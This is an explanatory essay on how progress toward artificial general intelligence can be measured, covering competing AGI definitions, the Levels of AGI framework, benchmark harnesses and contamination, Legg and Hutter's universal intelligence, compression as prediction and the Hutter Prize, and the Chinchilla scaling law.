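# Evaluating progress toward artificial general intelligence: quantitative benchmarks and holistic judgement

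## What counts as progress toward AGI, and two ways of judging it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and several other companies now name AGI as their goal. People can judge how near AGI is in two ways. One is to measure AI systems, by setting tasks and counting successes or by checking how well the systems predict data they have not seen. The other is holistic judgement, in which people who know a system from wide use weigh varied evidence about it without a fixed scoring formula.

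In September 2026 people drew opposite conclusions about AGI from the same evidence. On 3 September OpenAI began to release a model called GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains a series of AGI tests, had run it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. At the launch OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The foundation wrote that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The disagreement is partly about how the foundation ran the test and partly about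 what "AGI" means.

### Competing definitions

Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, point out that this wording does not specify which tasks or which people. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, have since specified the tasks by dividing human cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. An assessor tests the system on each faculty, gives a sample of people the same tasks, and reports where the system falls in the human distribution. On this view, a system that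 lags behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence, so progress largely means improving the weakest faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), whose definition appears in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The definition takes account of what the system started with (its priors), how much practice or data it had (its experience), and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones (generalisation difficulty). He thinks a list of things a system can do is the wrong way to judge its intelligence. According to ARC Prize, developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data,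 which hides how well it copes with anything new. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after an hour and the other after a million practice rounds, the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's definition. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues accept that this definition could be used to measure progress, but they object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. They also object that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, which law or custom may prevent. OpenAI may be moving away from the term. It published new principles in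 2026 that put less weight on AGI than the Charter did, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

A system can come close to meeting one of these definitions and fall well short of another. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels in the run with the more helpful software. That is roughly what Chollet's definition requires, though within a single family of puzzles. Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, cited other results alongside the Charter: 59.3% on a collection of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Neither percentage compares Astra with people, so strictly they do not refute a claim that it outperforms them, but a system that scores 41.4% on set workflows is hard to call highly autonomous across most paid work. Conversely,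 a system trained on exhaustive records of office work might outperform people at most jobs and still be very bad at learning a new board game.

### Breadth and level: the Levels of AGI framework

Some of the disagreement over AGI comes from confusing breadth of ability with level of performance. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that breadth is what matters, and that AGI had therefore already arrived. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, does not yet perform well enough for its breadth to count.

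Their framework distinguishes performance, which is how a system compares with people on a given task, from generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. The table uses their examples from 2023, and they call the placements approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
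| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

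From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, an assessor would compare a system's English prose with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The overall rating means that a system reaches at least that level on most tasks, so it can perform well above it on some. The authors estimated that the chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, which made them Emerging AGI overall. Researchers call such very uneven ability jaggedness.

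The framework is useful in arguments about whether AGI exists because people who agree entirely about a system may still disagree about which performance level counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's notion of AGI at the Emerging level, Legg's at Competent, and OpenAI's at Virtuoso.

The "general" column is less well worked out. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must master, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but short of 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. Refusing a general rating is therefore easier than granting one. An assessor can refuse it by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, but to grant it, assessors would need what the paper calls a living benchmark, to which testers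 keep adding new tasks, and the paper does not supply one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), propose five degrees of generality. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents their scheme as a response to Morris and colleagues offering only two categories, narrow and general. The objection seems right, since a system that handles text and code superbly but cannot follow a video does not fit well in either column.

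### The vocabulary of measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. In the first ARC-AGI benchmark, from 2019, the system is given a few examples of coloured squares on a grid and must produce the grid that completes the pattern.

A score is most informative when the test is held out, meaning that the testers keep its questions from the system and its developers until scoring. Otherwise, the answers may have been in the system's training data. Science News reported in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model answered more than a quarter of the questions in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. But OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development and had access to the test data while developing the model, so outsiders could not tell how much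 of the score reflected mathematical ability.

To compare a system with humans, the tester also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks. The system's ranking depends on who is in that group. Burnell and colleagues recommend a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the skill. A system that translates Finnish into Korean as well as the average translator of that pair would be at the 50th percentile by Morris and colleagues' rule, but above almost everybody in a representative sample.

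The harness is the software that controls a model's memory, tools and prompts during a test. Astra's two scores differ because they came from different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra reached 99.9% with this second harness.

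Burnell and colleagues compare the difficulty to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, because testing a bare model reveals little about what people will actually use. They add that the human participants should have the same tools. According to The Decoder, OpenAI made a similar case about an earlier model, arguing that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires a standard setup. Both are right, because the two figures serve different purposes. The lower one is for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the higher one estimates what Astra can do with the features its own developer built for it.

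Neither figure shows whether success at ARC-AGI-3 is a sign of general intelligence. That depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. For example, a history quiz meant to test memory becomes a test of web search if the system can go online. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, told Science News that the first ARC benchmark might only assess image recognition, since earlier language models could solve similar puzzles when given the grids as text.

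A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. A bar exam result is a tolerable proxy for a person's competence as a lawyer, because a candidate who passes has usually learned a good deal else along the way. A machine that passes may not have learned those other things. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that a system cannot necessarily do what a person with the same exam score could do.

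### The case for scores and the case for judgement

Other people can check a score. After Astra launched, TNW and others compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the figures came from different harnesses. TNW corrected the comparison using ARC Prize's own table, which gives like-for-like scores of 62.7% and 7.8%. An impression that a model has become much cleverer cannot be corrected this way. Testers can also repeat the measurement on a new model next year, though Burnell and colleagues warn that one run is not enough, because the same system can give wildly different results on the same task. David Rein of the research nonprofit METR told Science News that companies' benchmark results reveal little about ability in the real world, but he accepted that they give reasonable information for comparing models.

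A measurement can also show that the testers were wrong. ARC Prize had expected efficient use of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI systems, but its own data contradicted this.

The first argument for holistic judgement is that, as Morris and colleagues say, no one can list every task a sufficiently general intelligence could do. They want an AGI benchmark to include open-ended and interactive tasks, which may need qualitative evaluation, and they suspect that these tasks are closer to real use than tests that are easy to automate. Most tests up to early 2025 consisted of separate problems with known answers, whereas people at work often have to discover what the problem is, whether it has a solution, and when to give up. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this by requiring the player to infer the goal, but its games are still closed-ended and deterministic.

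Someone who works with a system every day will notice things that fall outside any such format. After using Astra, Goertzel told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Burnell and colleagues do not count creativity among their ten faculties, partly because the quality of a new idea is subjective. They would measure only the processes that contribute to creativity, such as flexible thinking, so a cognitive profile would not be the obvious way to check whether Goertzel is right about Astra.

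Experienced judges reach different verdicts. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI came with language, because language models can handle an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, concludes that the models do not yet qualify, because they consume so much text and computing power. Much of this disagreement is again about definitions. Agüera y Arcas is judging breadth, while Bach's standard is close to Chollet's. If judges state their definitions beforehand, they can at least find out whether they disagree about the system or only about what counts as AGI.

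### If general intelligence does not exist

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, would reject the inquiry as framed. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. She argues that different abilities trade off against one another. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for the same reason they are poor long-term planners. In a podcast interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's website, Preposterous Universe, she used computer science terms to describe this as a tension between exploring and exploiting. The Santa Fe Institute's lecture summary *Transmission Versus Truth* adds old age, with its capacities for caregiving and passing on culture. If these abilities trade off against one another, there is no single scale on which to mark a human level. She thinks similar limits apply to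 machines.

Other sceptics question the idea of general intelligence in humans. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor, g. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, disputes this explanation and thinks intelligence tests reflect what a culture currently values. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether humans are general at all. They would replace the goal of AGI with that of a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do things people can't.

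Gopnik's argument is strong against the idea of a single inner capacity that systems have in different amounts. It is weaker against Morris and colleagues, who define generality as a range of tasks, because a system could cover a wide range with many unrelated abilities. In people, the trade-offs arise within a single brain and a single life. Tests are needed to find out whether a machine that can call on separate modules must face the same ones.

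There would still be plenty to test. Burnell and colleagues' ten percentiles remain informative even if nobody adds them up, and an assessor could check whether a gain in one faculty brings a loss in another, as Gopnik's view suggests it might. Assessors could also time how quickly a system learns a specified new task, or record how well, and at what cost, it does a particular job. The last of these is closer to what Ben Recht of Berkeley cares about; he told Science News that he does not think it matters whether these systems are generally intelligent. But there would no longer be a point at which AGI had been reached. "Progress toward AGI" would be shorthand for progress on a list of abilities, and the debate would shift to which abilities belong on the list.

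## Deciding whether partial progress can be measured at all

An assessor who has defined AGI may still be unable to say how close a system is to it. Calling a system "half way to AGI" assumes a scale with a start, an end and units in between, but a definition usually specifies only the end. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) argues that comparison is more basic than measurement. One system can be more intelligent than another even if intelligence has no natural unit, and some pairs of systems may not be comparable at all.

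### The argument from cognitive synergy

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, tried to explain why researchers could roughly agree on tests for a finished AGI but not on any test for a system 25% or 50% of the way there. One test for a finished AGI was whether a robot could pass university on the same terms as human students. One candidate for measuring partial progress was the coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar American house, finds what it needs and makes coffee. Some researchers thought passing tests like this would require a system well on the way to AGI. Others suspected that engineers could pass them with a narrow system built for the purpose, and nobody could settle the matter without many people trying very hard for a long time.

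Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation starts from cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components helping one another. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) argues that a component working on one kind of memory runs into a combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities multiply faster than it can search them, and that the other components help it narrow the search. Suppose an AGI needs ten such components. With all ten it reaches human level, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it may hardly be able to do anything. The list of ten is only an illustration. Goertzel and Wigmore expected many workable designs, each of which would lose most of its ability if a few parts were missing.

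Synergy alone would not make progress unmeasurable. A system with eight components would still outscore one with six, though its score would greatly understate how much of the work was done. The argument depends on a stronger assumption, which they called tricky cognitive synergy. It holds that for any given task, some system much simpler than any six of the ten components does the task much better than those six. They thought this plausible because a component that must cooperate with many others may have to be more complicated than one that works alone, or may be harder to build. In their experience with OpenCog, Goertzel's own AGI design, fitting a process closely to the others tended to take more work than preparing a similar one for separate use.

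If the assumption is true, a narrow program can beat a partly built AGI on any intermediate test. Scores on these tests therefore can't show that a system is generally intelligent or that its design is flawed. Goertzel and Wigmore advised developers not to worry much about impressive intermediate results, since two-thirds of a human brain may not be much use either. This argument suits anyone defending an unfinished system, but they denied wanting to avoid tests and acknowledged that their argument was qualitative and proved nothing.

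### The replies in 2011

The assumption allows a different narrow system to win each test. Russell Wallace focused on this in an email discussion that Goertzel copied below the essay. He wrote that a single test is of little use because a system that does very well on it may be unable to do anything else, so assessors should use a compound test of many different tasks.

Goertzel answered that developers could game the compound test too, by bundling specialised programs together. If the assessor simply averaged the results, he argued, such a bundle would match or beat a real AGI project until the project was rather advanced. Another participant, Tim Tyler, suggested having a machine generate large numbers of tests, as Shane Legg had done. Goertzel objected that different ways of weighting the tests would rank different systems first.

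Richard Loosemore wanted to see how a system had acquired its abilities. A robot that could make coffee would interest him only if the same robot had learned a series of skills up to and including that one. Goertzel replied that a developer could program in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually, as if it were learning. Loosemore admitted that his proposal was a gut feeling and that he could do little to make it more rigorous.

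Wang has since given Loosemore's idea a firmer basis. He distinguishes a system's skill at a given moment from the rate at which its skill grows with experience, and he thinks the rate is closer to what people mean by intelligence. Humans start life with fairly similar abilities, so an adult's skill is a rough guide to how well that person learns, but a computer program may have had its skill from the start and be unable to learn. Wang therefore recommends testing improvement over time. Goertzel's objection still applies, because a developer who controls where the system starts can fake the improvement unless the tester chooses tasks the developer could not have prepared for.

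Goertzel himself thought that such tasks might work. In the same discussion he described a test in which several systems would have to learn many different kinds of tasks, not announced in advance. He thought it promising but complicated. He also predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on it until they reached a critical level of completeness, when their abilities would jump. If he was right, the test would reveal which systems were grab-bags, but it would not distinguish a half-finished AGI from one that would never work.

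He also conceded that people who work within a particular design can measure progress in a way that makes sense to them, to the extent that they trust the design. For example, the OpenCog team could observe that more of the system's components were working together, but this would mean very little to an outsider who doubted that OpenCog would ever lead to AGI.

### The 2012 roadmap

Goertzel also co-wrote a proposal for judging partial progress, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which drew on a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. The paper lists 14 areas of human competence, including perception, memory, reasoning, planning, emotion and social interaction. It then describes scenarios in which a system would have to use these abilities, including a preschool, a high-school classroom, unfamiliar video games and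 the coffee test. Each scenario was to have a set of tasks that together covered all 14 areas. In one preschool task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching, then moves it to a blue box after Sam has left. When Sam comes back, the system must say where Sam thinks the ball is.

The roadmap gives a rough meaning to "half way". If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the areas, in several scenarios, its makers could claim interesting progress. At 50% they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were almost there. Adams and colleagues warn that this reading is qualitative, with no obvious way to derive a precise measure from it. They also say their list of competencies is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. Counting areas gives emotion the same weight as reasoning, and the roadmap offers no argument for doing so.

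They anticipated the grab-bag problem, which they called the "big switch statement", in which a simple program recognises the task and hands it to the right specialist program. They proposed setting fairly broad families of tasks in an environment that the developers had not seen, such as an arbitrary preschool. Many of the competencies also involve learning, so the specialist programs would have to learn a good deal. This makes cheating harder, and a bundle of programs that could cope with any preschool would be a considerable achievement anyway.

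Another difficulty, which they took from earlier work by John Laird and Robert Wray, is harder to remedy. A design that meets some of the requirements for AGI may be impossible to extend to the rest without losing what it already does. A system that covers half the competencies might therefore be further from success than a less impressive one. The roadmap left this problem to individual research groups. Goertzel's 2014 survey, *Artificial General Intelligence*, still described metrics for partial progress as "controversial and problematic".

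### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a single number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
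- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The sign Σ means that the formula adds up the results for all of them.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
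- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they regard preferring simple explanations as part of intelligence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The formula also gives specialists low scores, as one would hope. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well in one environment with a small weight and badly in almost all others, so it scores lower than a crude learner that only records which actions have been rewarded.

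Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of these may run forever, and there is no general method for telling which will stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and present Υ as a definition that practical tests could approximate, for example by generating environments at random and weighting the agent's results by program length.

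Even with an exact value, we could not tell how close a system was to AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score, since much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might score nearly as well. Adams and colleagues similarly argue that a mathematical definition of general intelligence would not address the "human-level" part.

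The formula also depends on a choice of weights, because an environment that takes a short program on one reference machine may take a longer one on another. The two lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the machines. This difference is harmless for many purposes, but here K is an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

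Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Υ when it and the measure use the same reference machine. Whatever AIXI's first action is, there is an environment that never again rewards an agent that starts with that action and always gives full reward to an agent that starts with any other. They then chose a reference machine for the measure that gives this environment almost all the weight, so AIXI scores close to 0 and every agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. They also proved that, for any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, one can choose a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

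A defender of Υ could reasonably exclude these contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural, but would then need a rule for telling natural machines from unnatural ones. Nobody had found a satisfactory rule. Requiring a short translation to some accepted machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the accepted machine. Under most ordinary choices, Υ would probably rate a general learner as more intelligent than Deep Blue, but the ranking of two capable systems with different strengths could depend on which machine is chosen.

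### Choosing the weights

The same problem arises with only two tests. Suppose one covers office work and the other covers learning unfamiliar games, each marked out of 100.

| | Office work | New games | Equal weights | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90 | 30 | 60 | 48 |
| System Y | 50 | 60 | 55 | 57 |

X leads if the tests count equally, and Y leads if new games count for 70%. The two systems tie when office work counts for three-sevenths (about 43%) of the score. An employer might reasonably give office work more weight than that, while someone who shares François Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills would give it less. Further testing cannot settle who is right, because they disagree about what matters. Modern composite scores involve the same choice, however many tests they combine.

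If one system is at least as good as another on every test and better on some, it leads under any positive weights, so an assessor can report this progress without defending a formula. This works only if the tests are limited to abilities that somebody cares about. Leike and Hutter proved that if all computable environments count, no agent is ahead of another in this way, because for any agent some environment rewards its behaviour and punishes its rival's.

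Burnell and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that there was still no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. Their ten-part profile leaves open how to weight the parts, but someone must choose weights to judge which of two systems with different strengths is closer to AGI.

### What language models did to the argument

Goertzel pointed out in 2011 that people who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, whereas the programs that solved such analogies could do nothing else of use. A single large language model, by contrast, can solve analogies, translate, write code and answer exam questions, and later models have generally improved on many such tasks together. A better result on one task is therefore some evidence of better results on others, which tricky cognitive synergy gave no reason to expect. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) acknowledged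 that language models had gone well beyond earlier AI systems on a wide range of tasks, including some that many experts had expected only from a system with human-level competence overall. If a language model is a partly complete AGI, the strong hypothesis is false, because partly complete systems are outperforming specialized ones.

Goertzel classifies language models as narrow AI with an unusually broad scope, roughly a subset of the tasks that people have illustrated on the Internet. That would make them narrow rivals, as his hypothesis predicted, but not of the kind it predicted. The hypothesis was that each test would have its own simple rival, and a model trained on much of the Internet is neither simple nor confined to one test. One way to check his classification is to give the models tasks unlike anything in their training data.

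ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to that, and the steep like-for-like rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks a little like the jump Goertzel predicted. But two models from one company are too few to distinguish a jump from fast, steady improvement. The games also all belong to one family, whereas Goertzel wanted different kinds of tasks.

The weaker claim of cognitive synergy remains plausible because abilities are jagged, and one weak ability can spoil a job that depends on several. Suppose a job has ten independent steps, all of which must go right. A system that gets each step right 50% of the time will finish about one job in a thousand. At 90% per step it finishes 35% of jobs, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Someone who tested only whole jobs would see almost no progress for a long time and then a steep rise, much as Goertzel and Wigmore expected, while someone who tested the steps would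 see improvement throughout. Partial progress is measurable in this example, but a system that gets 90% of steps right is nine-tenths of the way there when measured by steps and about a third of the way when measured by whole jobs.

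## Measuring a system by how well it predicts

Any combined test of general intelligence needs someone to choose the tasks and their weights. Measuring prediction partly avoids this. A tester has the system predict each piece of a large body of text from what came before, and records how much probability it gave to the piece that actually followed. People write about almost everything, so almost any knowledge can help. A system that can multiply will predict what follows "17 × 24 =" better than one that cannot, and a system that can follow a chess game will better predict the next move in a commentary. The tester still influences the weights by choosing the text, since predicting cookery books takes different knowledge from predicting court judgments.

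Mahoney (2006) argues in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that ideal prediction of text would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. On this argument, a program that could calculate how likely every reply was in a human conversation could hold one by picking likely replies. Mahoney gives a more modest example in *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, where a good model of English assigns a high probability to "recognize speech" and a low one to "reckon eyes peach", though the two sound much alike. The Turing test argument concerns perfect prediction, so it doesn't establish what a partial improvement is worth.

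### Log loss, bits per character and perplexity

Language models read text as tokens, which may be characters, parts of words or whole words. Log loss charges a model for each token according to the probability it had given that token. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, writes the total for a text X as

$$L(X) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

- x with the subscript t is the token at position t, and x with the subscript <t is everything before it.
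- p is the probability that the model gave to that token.
- T is the number of tokens.
- L is the total log loss in bits. A token that the model thought certain costs nothing, one with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and each further halving costs another bit.

Dividing L by the number of tokens gives the average log loss, also called cross-entropy. Dividing it by the number of characters gives bits per character. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss per token:

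$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{L(X)/T}$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Suppose a model reads one character at a time and has to predict the word "the" followed by a space.

| Character | Probability the model gave it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1/8 | 3 |
| h | 1/2 | 1 |
| e | 1/2 | 1 |
| space | 1/2 | 1 |

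The total is 6 bits for four characters, or 1.5 bits per character, and the perplexity is about 2.8. A model that simply gave the 26 letters and the space equal chances would need about 4.75 bits per character and have a perplexity of 27. Confident mistakes raise the total sharply. If the first model had given "h" a probability of 1/1,024, that letter alone would have added 10 bits.

### Prediction as compression

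The compressed text is also roughly 6 bits long. A method called arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first characters in proportion to their probabilities. The letter "t" gets a slice one-eighth wide. The coder divides that slice among the possible second characters, keeps the half that belongs to "h", and repeats the process for the remaining characters. After four characters the slice is 1/64 wide, and specifying a number inside it takes about 6 binary digits. A decoder with the same model can redraw the slices and read off the text. According to Greene, the method needs only a couple of bits more than the theoretical minimum, even for a long text.

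A compressor can also be treated as a predictor, because giving a continuation a short code amounts to treating it as likely. Better predictions therefore make the file smaller, and doubling the probability assigned to the token that actually occurs saves one bit (He, 2026, *tufazip*). This assumes that the decoder already has the model, which may be very large.

### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter co-authored the universal intelligence measure, which cannot be computed. He also sponsors the Hutter Prize, a compression contest scored by file size, which anyone can measure. The contest began in 2006 with 100 million bytes of Wikipedia and now uses enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump from March 2006. According to the prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, a program that compresses this file better than its predecessors probably has to be smarter.

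Under the Hutter Prize rules, an entrant submits a compression program that produces a self-extracting archive, and the archive must reproduce the file exactly. The score is the combined length of the program and the archive, so an entrant gains nothing by hiding parts of Wikipedia in the program. The software may not use the network, outside dictionaries or a graphics processor. It may use 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours on the organisers' test laptop. A new record of S bytes, against an old record of L, earns

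$$€500{,}000 \times \frac{L-S}{L}$$

provided that the improvement is at least 1%.

Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll held the record on the Hutter Prize's list in April 2026 with 110,793,128 bytes, which had won them €7,950 in 2024. Mahoney's own benchmark ranks compressors on the same file, with looser hardware limits and no prize money. Its leading entry was 107.3 million bytes in March 2026. By November, cmix-neif 2.0 had reached 89.35 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*. A Hutter Prize record also requires the organisers to check the entry and allow at least 30 days of public comment, so a place on Mahoney's list does not count as one.

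The two totals work out to about 0.89 and 0.71 bits per character, counting each byte as a character. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated the limit for written English at about 1 bit. He had people guess a passage letter by letter and used the number of guesses to estimate how predictable the text was to them. His bounds, published in 1951, ran from about 0.6 to 1.3 bits when the reader had seen the previous hundred letters. The compressors' totals don't show that they now predict English as well as people do, because the texts differ. Shannon's contained only letters and spaces, while enwik9 is full of repetitive markup, which is easy to predict, and hard-to-predict names and numbers.

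### Goertzel's objection

In the comments under the 2011 essay by Goertzel and Wigmore, a reader, Josh Jordan, asked why the Hutter Prize was not a good, ungameable measure of progress toward AGI. Goertzel replied that the easiest way to make a small gain was to tweak the statistics of an existing compressor, which would not bring AGI closer. He thought a human-like mind linked to a compressor would probably do very well, but he doubted that there were feasible steps between the two. If so, the contest could not be used to identify a project that was halfway to AGI. He called the whole discussion "qualitative and hand-wavy".

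The prize's history supports his point about tuning. Each winner from 2021 to 2024 cut the total by between 1.0% and 1.6%. The main changes in Orav and Knoll's *fx2-cmix* included a new order for the articles and a revised way of transforming Wikipedia's text before compression. The rules even allow a program that fails on every other file. One 2026 submission, *cmix-obias*, adapts a program built on *fx2-cmix* and several older compressors.

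He may have been too pessimistic about intermediate progress in compression. The best total on Mahoney's list fell by 17% between March and November 2026, far more than tuning had usually achieved. Tom's Hardware reports that the twelve programs ahead of He's entry all combine a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, with hand-built models. Still, it's hard to see these programs as partly built AGIs, because their makers designed them to compress text.

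The scoring also penalises programs for storing knowledge. He's program, tufazip, starts with a small trained network that takes up 4.33 million bytes and learns the rest while it reads the file. When he tried a larger starting network, it predicted the text better, but storing it took more bytes than the better predictions saved. A network with a billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would be as big as the file. For this reason, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, considers the prize impeccable in theory but directed at the wrong kind of system. Gwern would test predictors on text written after they were submitted and let entrants build on the current champion's predictions.

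The small scale has some merit, though. Any knowledge built into a program counts against its score, and the program must learn the rest from one file, so doing well shows something close to the learning efficiency that François Chollet calls intelligence. The prize is a better measure of that efficiency than of how much a large model can do.

### Scaling laws

Developers of large models usually leave out the size of the program and measure log loss on held-out text. They found that this loss falls in a regular way as they add parameters and training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the pattern and published it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers know it as the Chinchilla law, after the model the team then built:

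$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- L is the average loss per token, here in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable.
- A = 406.4 and α = 0.34 determine how much the loss falls with more parameters.
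- B = 410.7 and β = 0.28 do the same for data.

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives a predicted loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.94 for roughly the same compute. Developers had been making their models too large for the data they used. The constants are less certain than they look, since Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and put E nearer 1.82.

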